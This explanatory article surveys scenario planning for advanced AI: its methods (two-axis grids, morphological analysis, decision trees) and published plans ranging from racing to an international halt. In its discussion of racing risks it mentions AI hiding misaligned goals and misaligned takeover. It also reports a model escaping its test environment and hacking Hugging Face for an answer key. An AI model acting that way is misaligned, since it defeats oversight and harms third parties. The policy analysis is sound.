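# Scenario planning for advanced AI: mapping the options from racing to a negotiated halt

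## Scenarios, forecasts and plans: terms and background

Scenario planning for advanced AI means describing, in concrete detail, several courses that AI development could take, and working out what governments and companies could do in each. The courses range from continued racing, through slowdowns by single companies or countries, to an international deal or an outright ban. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and climate bodies plan in much the same way. Nonprofits and think tanks do most of the scenario planning for AI, and they focus mainly on superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading companies are trying to.

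### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

Writers on AI often use these words interchangeably, partly because a single document can contain everything they refer to. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, published one such document, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is the successor to *AI 2027*, a story in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

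That is a scenario, meaning a concrete, internally consistent account of how events could unfold, with no claim that it is the most likely course. A forecast states how likely an event is, or what its author most expects. The project has made a forecast too, and by its own estimate the scenario probably won't come true. It puts the chance that something like this deal happens at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors. An unlikely scenario can still be useful. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of a forecasting textbook, allows for low-probability scenarios because thinking through the extremes can get people to prepare for them early.

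*AI 2040* belongs to a narrower kind, the prescriptive scenario, which shows governments or companies carrying out a recommended policy and what would follow. It calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The deal is the recommendation, but the effects described, such as economic growth and job losses, are meant as predictions. The objection that the signatories would cheat within a year disputes one of these predictions, so it would do more damage than the objection that Washington and Beijing will never sign, which the 5 to 20% estimate already largely takes into account.

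The plan within this scenario is the set of actions that someone could take. Governments forbid runaway AI progress, companies publish their research, and other firms and countries get the chance to catch up. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing. The plan fits in a paragraph. The reason given for writing a whole story around it is that most AI policy proposals fail once somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. Advocates of this exercise, which they call "scenario scrutiny", complain that hardly anyone applies it to a policy they favour.

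A map of options compares several plans and shows where they differ. *AI 2040* contrasts its Plan A with plans B, C, D and S, which the website Timewell describes as sabotaging China, using some of the American lead for safety, racing at full speed, and halting indefinitely. These are all options for the United States, and a map drawn up in Beijing or Brussels would include different ones. The letters in *AI 2040* also aren't standard, since Ryan Greenblatt, one of its six authors, had used A to E for a different set of plans in October 2025.

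*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) maps four courses as a rough tree: light regulation, an American national project, mutual threats of sabotage, and a worldwide halt. For simplicity, the diagram omits every branch that ends in catastrophe, which makes each course look safer than Barnett and Scher think it is.

### Choice and chance

A branch point is a moment in a scenario when a decision or an uncertain event determines which of several paths follows. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026), which formalizes a crisis-planning method from game theory, lists decisions and events separately. "Options" are the actions open to an actor, and "events" come from outside. For example, offering China a deal is an option for an American president, while next year's best training method turning out to need a tenth of the chips is an event, because nobody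 can decide whether it happens.

Whether something counts as a choice or an uncertainty depends on the actor. Beijing chooses how to answer the offer, while Washington has to estimate what that answer will be. Because the answer depends partly on the offer, Pitz and Ferraz have each actor weigh its options by how it expects the others to react. Public reaction matters too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that awareness of what AI might do already affects public sentiment and may feed back into decisions, so a map of technical progress alone would miss many of the branching points.

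Some of what planners treat as chance is already settled but not yet known. One example is presumably how hard it is to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. Research might uncover the answer before planners have to decide, which is one reason to pick signposts in advance. Signposts are observable events or measurements that show which path the world is on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, suggests one: if AI systems can finish multiweek software projects on their own, planners who had assumed a long wait for advanced AI should revise their assumptions.

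A map needs branches for both choices and chance events. Without chance events, it would treat everything as under the reader's control and offer no fallback for bad luck. Readers also need to see the choices, because odds alone don't show them what they can do. Sarma and colleagues think this is part of why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

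Kokotajlo's own numbers show the difference. Besides the 5 to 20% for the deal, he told 80,000 Hours that there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the deal happened. The overall risk then breaks up like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(deal) × P(catastrophe | deal) + P(no deal) × P(catastrophe | no deal)

A bystander who wants to know the overall risk needs every term, but a president who could bring the deal about mainly needs the two conditional ones, the risk with a deal and the risk without, because the 5 to 20% estimate is partly a guess about what that president will do.

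### Why people fear a race

The case against racing is a chain of steps, and people who reject its conclusion usually break it at one particular link.

Researchers build better AI models by writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and AI systems now do much of the coding. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that code per engineer had reached eight times its earlier level by the second quarter of 2026, but added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

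If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement can bring the next one sooner. Very fast progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate fit into months. One reason for doubt is that research also needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. A company with unlimited AI researchers but a fixed stock of chips would still have to wait to run its experiments. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

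How fast all this goes matters because of the takeoff, the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. A takeoff might last months or years. (Kokotajlo uses the word for the point at which AI research becomes fully automated, and his median estimate for that is the end of 2028.)

AI developers are afraid to stop because a pause could erase their lead, the time by which one company or country is ahead of the next. Suppose, for illustration, that automation has made research ten times faster. A rival three months behind would then trail by two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and a leader that paused for three months would lose that entire lead. Anthropic has said that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would only change who leads. Tom's Hardware, reporting this, wrote that such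 a joint pause was obviously not going to happen.

That verdict may have been premature. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and stay at each limit until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing comparable data and offering to work on shared measures. These steps still fall far short of a commitment. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and not to slow down alone.

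Racing leaves less time for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. Kokotajlo thinks a few months won't be enough, mainly because the worst failures may stay hidden. A capable system might realise that it has the wrong goals and conceal this until concealment no longer mattered, so developers can't simply test, fix and test again. He also expects them to have to stop and redo training several times. As a warning, he points to an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. The case shows a model doing serious harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but not one hiding a long-term goal, which is a more frightening claim and much harder to test.

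OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) answers the argument about time by saying that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, so the speed-up would help safety work as well. Kokotajlo partly agrees, since he doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in a decade and hopes that huge numbers of AI researchers will. But those AI researchers have to be trustworthy before anyone relies on their answers, and a racing company may not have time to find out whether they are. Establishing that trust seems to be the central problem, and more speed doesn't obviously help with it.

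The feared outcome is misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control over humanity. Barnett and Scher regard it as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. These are judgements, and nobody has a track record on the question. The AI Futures Project thinks a race would be unsafe even if alignment succeeded, because a handful of people would then control the world's only superintelligences.

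Proposals to break the chain differ in how much they restrict AI development. A slowdown lets progress continue at a deliberately reduced pace, while a pause stops it for a set or short period. A halt has no end date and lasts until some stated condition is met. A prohibition is a legal ban on building a class of AI, with penalties and enforcement. Any of these measures that binds rivals will need verification, which is how each party checks that the others comply. Verification is needed mainly because a party could run a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties.

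### The actors

The governments of the United States and China matter most. The United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it controls exports of advanced chips. China has the main rival industry. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is wrong, an American slowdown would give China the lead.

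Companies decide how to divide their compute between research, serving customers and safety. Chip makers supply that compute, and the data centres that house it are hard to hide. According to an estimate given to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large sites that countries could declare to one another. Governments looking for something to count and inspect therefore tend to start with chips.

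Other states are involved mainly through the supply chain. In *AI 2040*, the deal begins with the United States and China and eventually includes every country that has a major AI programme or helps make chips. The think tank CFG warns that power could concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, at the expense of everyone else's economic security, particularly the European Union's.

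### Where AI stands in December 2026, and what is in dispute

No company yet has top-expert AI, meaning AI that matches or beats the best human experts in every field without being superintelligent, but AI already does some of the research that might produce it. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that models there were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks.

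Even so, the pace is in dispute. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. It can also be unclear whether a signpost chosen in advance has been reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

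Faster AI progress may not lead to an intelligence explosion. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one. Fitting five years into six months would take a tenfold speed-up, and the gains would have to keep producing further gains. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training work independently.

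Opinions on alignment vary even more widely. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of dedicated research before work on the most advanced AI can safely resume. Kokotajlo thinks a few years might be enough if a vast workforce of trustworthy AIs did the research. Kaplan, whose company is building the systems, writes of "our uncertainties about alignment" and concludes that AI must not improve itself without human oversight.

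More information may not close these gaps soon. Sarma et al. observe that even colleagues with similar training who study the same evidence often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be. Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

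People map scenarios so that they can prepare without first agreeing on the odds. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan while still disagreeing about how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want the same approach to AI. Someone who puts the chance of misaligned takeover at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% will not resolve that disagreement this year. They may still agree that companies will soon have to decide how much of their research AI may run unsupervised, and on what they would want to measure beforehand.

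## How a branching map is built

### From nuclear war to oil prices

Planning for several futures without first deciding how likely each one is dates from the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described different sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and used them to convince the US Air Force that such a crisis could end in many ways, some far worse than others. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, likens these scenarios to the plot synopsis of a play. Kahn left out probabilities because he meant the scenarios as planning tools, not forecasts. His best-known book, *On Thermonuclear War*, estimates casualties and describes how survivors would rebuild. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, detractors considered him a cynical cold warrior.

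Military planners then nearly abandoned the method, which Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* attributes to its complexity. Its best-known corporate user was the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and tried the method on two things his company couldn't predict: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would open its oil market. Two possibilities for each gave four scenarios. Wack (1985) admits in *Scenarios* that they helped little with decisions, because they pointed to obvious but conflicting strategies and gave managers no way to choose among them.

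Wack concluded that planners should first work out what is already certain. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares in about a week. Wack called these predetermined elements, meaning events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet arrived. In the oil market, he noticed that no country had both very large reserves and a use for all the money they could bring in. The countries with the most oil therefore had little reason to keep raising production to meet demand.

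This allowed Wack to rule futures out. One of the six scenarios that Shell's top managers saw in September 1972 assumed that oil would stay plentiful. For that to happen, explorers would have to find huge reserves in every oil region at once, the producing countries would have to deplete them willingly for their customers' benefit, and there would have to be no war or accident that interrupted supply, because there would be no spare capacity to make up a shortfall. Wack's team called it the "three-miracles" scenario and included it to show managers what their existing plans assumed. The 1973 version was a drawing of a river approaching rapids, with the whole three-miracles branch dammed off.

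Oil prices rose sharply that autumn, although the 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975. This account comes from Wack, who ran the programme and presents it as a success, but even he reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He also came to think that six scenarios were far too many, and in his second article of 1985 he describes telling a futurist that another set of six was "impenetrable". Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that the method became established at Shell only after the company had trained its staff and redesigned its whole planning system.

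### Two axes, four worlds

The grid that disappointed Wack is still popular. A planner lists the main uncertainties, picks the two that matter most, names two extremes for each, and crosses them to make four quadrants. The planner then writes a story for each quadrant and looks for actions that make sense in all four. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* suggests using as axes how fast AI becomes able to replace human work and how fast employers adopt it. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) crosses AI progress with workers' skills. In its "Stalled Progress" world, AI improves steadily but too few people have the skills to work with it. Businesses automate to fill the gaps, and the gains go to firms and regions that already have expertise.

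These scenario sets are mostly for employers. Snyder (2026), in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, offers business leaders four trajectories, starting from the conflicting signals of the previous six months, such as the Hugging Face hack. A map that works well for a company may not suit a ministry, because government planners can't treat a deal between Washington and Beijing as a matter of chance, as company planners can.

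A two-by-two grid gives four possible scenarios only if its axes are independent. If better AI always led to faster adoption, for example, the quadrant with rapid progress and slow adoption would be empty. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) generally assumes this link but acknowledges that legal or cultural barriers could break it.

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, RAND researchers Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) expanded the grid to eight worlds. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. One axis is centralization, meaning whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The other is the geopolitical outcome, which has four values: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives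 because development halts. The researchers chose worlds for their impact, not their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI and geopolitical experts.

| | AGI strengthens the US | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
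| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are not fully independent, since cheap training, for example, both spreads development and makes it harder for any one country to dominate. A bigger difficulty is that the second axis consists of outcomes, which are what a government wants to find out. The "strengthens the US" column shows an official what success might look like, but the official needs the assumptions listed under each story to learn how to achieve it. In the coalition scenario, for example, one assumption is that the United States keeps its lead in research and talent.

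Readers can easily overlook a factor that has no axis. RAND's table has no axis for alignment, so two worlds could share a cell even though the leading country can trust its AI in only one of them.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The planner lists the important parameters and the values each can take, writes out every combination, and discards any that contradict themselves. The planner then groups similar combinations and turns each group into a story. In 2023, the Government Office for Science used a version of this method with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing each extreme against every other left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

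The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios in July 2025 and has explained in unusual detail how it built them. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, each with a yes-or-no answer. One is whether AI agents can speed up the entire AI research process at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have a binding agreement restricting the most powerful models. The nine answers can be combined into 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds.

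The centre then discarded pairs and triplets of answers. For instance, it dropped every world with an all-out AI race between Washington and Beijing but no automated research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't give AI that much priority without it. Its methodology lists four such rules, and together they leave 210 worlds:

2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210

The published rules allow both answers to the question about economically useful agents. They also allow three of the four combinations of answers on open-weight models (those anyone can download) and guardrails against misuse, seven of the eight on the two questions about who is ahead and the one about a treaty, and five of the eight on automation, alignment and US–China rivalry. Together, the rules remove a little over half of the worlds, leaving 210. The centre cut these to about ten by judging which were similar and which mattered to policymakers.

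Some rules exclude worlds for reasons other than contradiction. The centre left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy and the set had to stay small. That is a reasonable choice for an exercise in preparedness, but it means that the number of harmful worlds in the set is not evidence that open models usually lead to disaster.

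A small error in a definition can also remove a scenario. One rule excludes cases with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no treaty. The centre defines that narrow lead as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. The rule makes sense only under the first definition, and then only if the front-runner is American. Read literally, the two lead conditions also fit a Chinese developer a full year ahead of everyone, so the rule seems to exclude a consistent scenario in which China is clearly winning.

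Experts found other problems. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 of them, excluding anyone from industry. Its first draft of the arms race scenario ended in acute conflict, but reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the centre wrote both endings. The finished set has five scenarios with two endings each. The centre's staff plot it on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is, which makes the branching set look like a grid.

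The reviewers included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and RAND's Jeff Alstott. Pavel and colleagues also thank Alstott for his support. Because the people who make these maps read one another's drafts, agreement between the maps is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been made independently.

The British update of June 2026 replaces yes-or-no answers with scores from 1 to 5 on six axes: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. This allows 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles, and the Government Office for Science wrote up five of them. The scores make scenarios easy to compare. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 on capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 on security and Open Frontier scores 2. In Open Frontier, free models have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones and attackers generally outpace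 defenders, so the two scenarios differ greatly in harm despite similar technical progress.

None of the five scenarios includes a policy response by the UK government, so a department can test its own policy against each one, which is their purpose. But they therefore contain no British choice points, so they can't show whether acting early would move the country from one scenario to another. The profiles also don't record the order in which things happen, which is true of morphological analysis generally.

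### Forward narrative

A forward narrative restores the order of events. The writer starts from the present, works out what each actor would do next given its knowledge and resources, and repeats this for each following period. Where the next event could plausibly go two ways, the story splits. *AI 2027* follows this method and has two endings, though it aims at predictive accuracy and recommends neither. The Centre for Future Generations used the technique to turn its groups of worlds into year-by-year stories, giving scenarios that began alike the same opening text.

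"Plateau", a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, is an example. In 2025 AI companies run short of good training data, and investors get nervous. Training runs still grow in 2026 because their data centres were already under construction before the downturn. Wack looked for predetermined elements of this kind. Early in 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last run with five times as much compute as any public model has used.

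If the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, but cheap and useful tools spread, and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, the world ends up worse off. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later a competitor releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. In December outsiders strip out the model's guardrails, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and town governments. A profile of scores could record both endings, but it wouldn't show why a technical success does more damage than a failure.

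The split is a matter of chance, since nobody decides whether the run works, but the damage in the second ending also depends on decisions. The competitor's leaders argue about how much to release, and governments decline to restrict open models because public services rely on them. Either group could have chosen differently, but the story has no branch where they do. Vivid narrative makes this easy to miss because each event seems to follow from the last. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a one in three chance of happening.

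Dates make a narrative easy to check. In "Plateau", for example, AI capabilities have levelled off by late 2026, but METR found in its October assessment of Anthropic that progress was speeding up.

### The decision tree, with a worked example

A decision tree separates choices from chance, which stories tend to mix together. By convention, squares are choices and circles are chance events, arranged from left to right in the order the decision maker meets them. The planner assigns a probability to each branch from a circle, given the choices and events that lead to it, and a value to each endpoint. The planner then works backwards from the right, averaging at each circle and picking the best branch at each square. Drawing the tree can expose mistakes even before anyone adds numbers.

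Suppose a government learns that AI systems at its leading companies can do nearly all the work of AI research. It faces two choices and two uncertainties, in this order:

1. Choice: let the companies automate research fully ("run"), or limit the chips they may use for it ("cap").
2. Chance: full automation makes progress very fast, or a shortage of compute keeps it slow.
3. Choice: offer the rival country a deal in which both sides cap research, or make no offer.
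4. Chance: the rival accepts or refuses.

Four nodes with two branches each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. Four of them are impossible, because the rival can't accept an offer that nobody made. Twelve remain:

| | No offer | Offer refused | Offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run; progress is fast | Unrestrained race | Race after failed diplomacy | Late deal, in the middle of an intelligence explosion |
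| Run; progress is slow | Ordinary competition | Ordinary competition, with an offer on record | Deal with time to spare |
| Cap; progress would have been fast | Explosion avoided at home, perhaps not abroad | The same, with the rival forewarned | Explosion avoided on both sides |
| Cap; progress would have been slow | Research delayed for little benefit | The same, with the rival forewarned | Both sides limit research that was not yet dangerous |

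The row that combines "cap" and "fast" should stay in the map, even though the two look inconsistent if a cap prevents very fast progress. "Fast" means that automation would cause an explosion without a cap, which is a fact about the technology whether or not the government ever finds out. The row also contains exactly the worlds in which the cap was worth having. A planner who deleted it, leaving nine paths, would count the cap's drawbacks but none of its benefits, and would always reject the cap.

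Someone filling in a morphological table might rule out combining "run" with "accepted", since a country can't both leave research unlimited and honour an agreed limit. The two don't conflict in this tree, because the research runs first and the limit comes later. In *AI 2040*, for example, the deal comes only in 2029.

If the offer and the reply come first instead, the government knows the rival's answer when it decides about the cap. The map still has twelve paths with the same labels, but "run" combined with "accepted" now means that the government has signed a limit and broken it, perhaps with a covert project. In the earlier order, that combination meant a late deal.

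The available plans change as well. In the original order, a government that lets research run can see how fast it goes before deciding on an offer, so it can plan to offer a deal only if progress is fast. A government that caps research never sees this speed. If each set of instructions the government could follow counts as a plan, four plans start with "run" and two with "cap". Putting the offer first also gives six plans, but not the same ones. One new plan is to cap research only if the rival does too, which is close to Anthropic's stated condition for a pause. The government can no longer wait to see the speed of progress before making an offer.

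A planner who moves the rival's reply to another place in the tree also has to estimate the probability of acceptance again. Before an intelligence explosion starts, the rival might refuse the offer because it thinks it has time to catch up, or it might find limits easier to accept while it is still close behind. Once it has watched the other side pull away, its reasons will be different.

Ideally, the government would learn the speed before it made either choice. It could then pick one of four combinations of cap and offer for each speed, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible plans instead of six. One attractive plan would cap research only if progress would be dangerously fast. But the surest way to learn the speed is to let the research run, and by then a cap may be too late. A trial on a limited number of chips could give an early reading, though it might miss effects that appear only at full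 scale. This difficulty is a practical reason to choose signposts early and to use adaptive pathways, which are plans that change course when a signpost appears.

Ten yes-or-no nodes already make 1,024 paths, so planners leave things out. This tree has no allies and no node for whether the companies obey the cap. It also treats the rival's reply as a chance event, although the rival is making its own plans and trying to guess what the government will do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, instead models the race as a series of games in which every player has its own actions and payoffs. In this model, cumulative risks such as misalignment and misuse can create conditions for cooperation. In a tree, a planner can record that possibility only by raising the probability of "accepts", and the diagram would not show the reason.

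## The range of options from racing to prohibition

People usually picture the options for advanced AI as a line. At one end, companies and countries build more capable systems as fast as they can. A slowdown, a pause and a halt come next, and prohibition is at the far end. Each step stops more AI development than the one before.

Planners can order the options by strictness, but also by how much time they leave for safety research, how much political will they need, and how easily a government could adopt them. A single scale would be enough if all of these rose and fell together, but published classifications order the options in different ways, and their categories don't correspond well.

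### What orders the published maps

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024), which Barnett and Scher cite as one of the works most similar to their own, compares three strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers an edge, and these developers use well-aligned AI to defend everyone else against dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies, formally or in effect, and rushes to gain a dominant position. A global moratorium slows or stops development above a certain capability level through international control of chips and large training runs.

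Martin and colleagues place these options on a grid rather than a line, to work out which strategy suits which conditions. One axis is how hard alignment is, from "today's methods will do" to "impossible for anything trained by deep learning". The other is how long it will take to build AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any task of economic or scientific value, from about three years to more than thirty.

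If there are decades left, cooperative development is the best option at every level of difficulty, because ordinary regulation and research have time to work. If there are fewer than five years and alignment is easy, strategic advantage does better. A moratorium is best when alignment is very hard and time is short or moderate, since it doesn't matter who builds a system that nobody can control. It also becomes more attractive when time is extremely short and alignment is easy, because misuse and instability could still do great damage. Martin and colleagues think the cases of moderate difficulty need the most further work.

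Someone who, like Kokotajlo, expects AI research to be fully automated by about the end of 2028 is therefore mostly choosing between strategic advantage and a moratorium. That choice depends largely on how hard alignment is.

In their grid, Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no strong preference among them before considering the two axes. A reader who expects a nationalised race to end in war should rate strategic advantage lower in every cell. The time axis is also awkward, because a moratorium lengthens the time available and a race shortens it. The axis therefore has to mean the time left if nobody adopts any of the three strategies.

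Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, sort their four scenarios by what governments do: Light-Touch, US National Project, Threat of Sabotage, and Off Switch and Halt. In the last, governments first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and may later use them. A country with an off switch could still be racing, because the switch restricts nothing until somebody uses it.

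Barnett and Scher's risk ratings suggest that these courses can't be ordered on a single scale. They rate Threat of Sabotage as safer than Light-Touch on loss of control and misuse, but more dangerous on war. They rate the US National Project as low-risk for misuse, partly because it limits the spread of advanced AI, but high-risk for war, loss of control and a bad outcome becoming permanent. They favour the halt and rate it at least as safe as the others on every danger, but list it as difficult to implement and slow to deliver the benefits of AI.

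*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders five plans from most to least political will, and the time available for safety work shrinks with it. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety. Plan D has little institutional support, so a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute. In Plan E, almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, and the main task is to create the missing political will. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover rises from Plan A to Plan E.

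The letters in *AI 2040*, from nine months later, stand for American policies, although they resemble the earlier scheme: a deal with China (A), sabotage (B), using the lead for safety (C), racing (D) and a halt (S). There is also a Plan C+, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, compares the risk under that plan with the risk under Plan D to show what the United States could gain by slowing down at home.

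Plan A means much the same thing in Greenblatt's 2025 scheme and in *AI 2040*, but Plan B does not. Greenblatt defines Plan B by an amount of time, while *AI 2040* defines it by a method, sabotage. A domestic slowdown that bought a full year would therefore be Plan B in Greenblatt's scheme but, it seems, Plan C+ in *AI 2040*. Greenblatt's Plan D describes a safety team working inside a race, while Plan D in *AI 2040* is the race itself. Greenblatt's scheme also has a Plan E, which *AI 2040* lacks, but it doesn't include a halt.

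*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) introduced a third set of letters in October 2026. (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the approach the paper argues against.) Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2040*, sorts its plans into two groups. His "Plan A" covers the plans in which the world manages a global pause, including Plan S and some others. His "Plan C" covers the plans for a world where the race continues, including B, C+, C and part of D, so it includes sabotaging China as one option.

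The table lines up the four original maps. The matches are approximate, and the last column shows where they break down.

| Course | Martin and colleagues | Barnett and Scher | Greenblatt | *AI 2040* | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing with light regulation | No category | Light-Touch | D and E | D | Greenblatt separates two levels of safety effort within the race |
| Spending a lead on safety | No category | No category | C | C | The lead may be one company's or the whole country's |
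| Slowing down by domestic law | Partly cooperative development | No clear match | B, if it buys a year or more | C+ | Greenblatt's letter depends on the time gained |
| State-led drive for dominance | Strategic advantage | US National Project | No clear match | No clear match | Neither lettered scheme has a separate plan for it |
| Sabotage | No category | Threat of Sabotage | B, if it buys a year or more | B | Barnett and Scher's threats are mutual; Plan B is an American campaign |
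| International slowdown | Cooperative development or global moratorium | Off Switch, before any Halt | A | A | Martin and colleagues' categories overlap here |
| Open-ended halt | Global moratorium | Halt | No category | S | A global moratorium can also be a mere slowdown |
| Permanent prohibition | No category | No category | No category | No category | The halts in the row above all allow for an eventual restart |

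The last row shows that in all four maps, the strictest course is one its designers expect to end. This is surprising because people often describe the debate as a choice between racing and a ban.

*AI 2040*'s Plan A is also hard to place in Martin and colleagues' scheme. It slows AI down through international control of compute, which sounds like their moratorium. But the AI Futures Project also wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders and keep developing AI, which sounds like cooperative development. Critics disagree about the plan's pace, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists among the most common objections both that it is still too fast and that it is far too slow.

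Analysts disagree even about which scenario describes the present. In 2024, Martin and colleagues judged Western policy to be closest to cooperative development, citing new safety institutes, reporting requirements and international summits. In 2025, Barnett and Scher called the current world similar to Light-Touch. In 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that the world was mostly still on Plan D, the race. The world changed over those two years, but differing definitions probably explain more of the disagreement, since a country can hold summits, require companies to file reports and race at the same time.

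### Where a single line fails

A planner who still wants to place the options on a single line must first choose what the line measures, because that choice changes the order. Martin and colleagues think cooperative development would be the easiest option to get governments to adopt, followed by strategic advantage, with a moratorium the hardest. If the line measured strictness instead, strategic advantage would move to the racing end, because its whole purpose is to go faster.

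Ordering the options by time looks more promising, since much of the purpose of the restrictions is to allow time for safety work, but it is misleading about sabotage. If American sabotage set China back by two years, and American companies used those years for safety, Greenblatt's scheme would put the result between a company's few months and a treaty's ten years. That is correct as a measure of time, but it makes sabotage look like a step towards a treaty. Wrecking Chinese data centres doesn't bring a treaty any nearer, and could easily put one out of reach. Alexander, whose test is whether a global pause happens, puts Plan B with the racing plans.

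Sabotage can substitute for an agreement, but it can also help hold one together. In *AI 2040*'s Plan A, each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's new data centres in case the deal collapses. Knowing that a plan relies on sabotage is therefore little help in placing it on the range from racing to prohibition.

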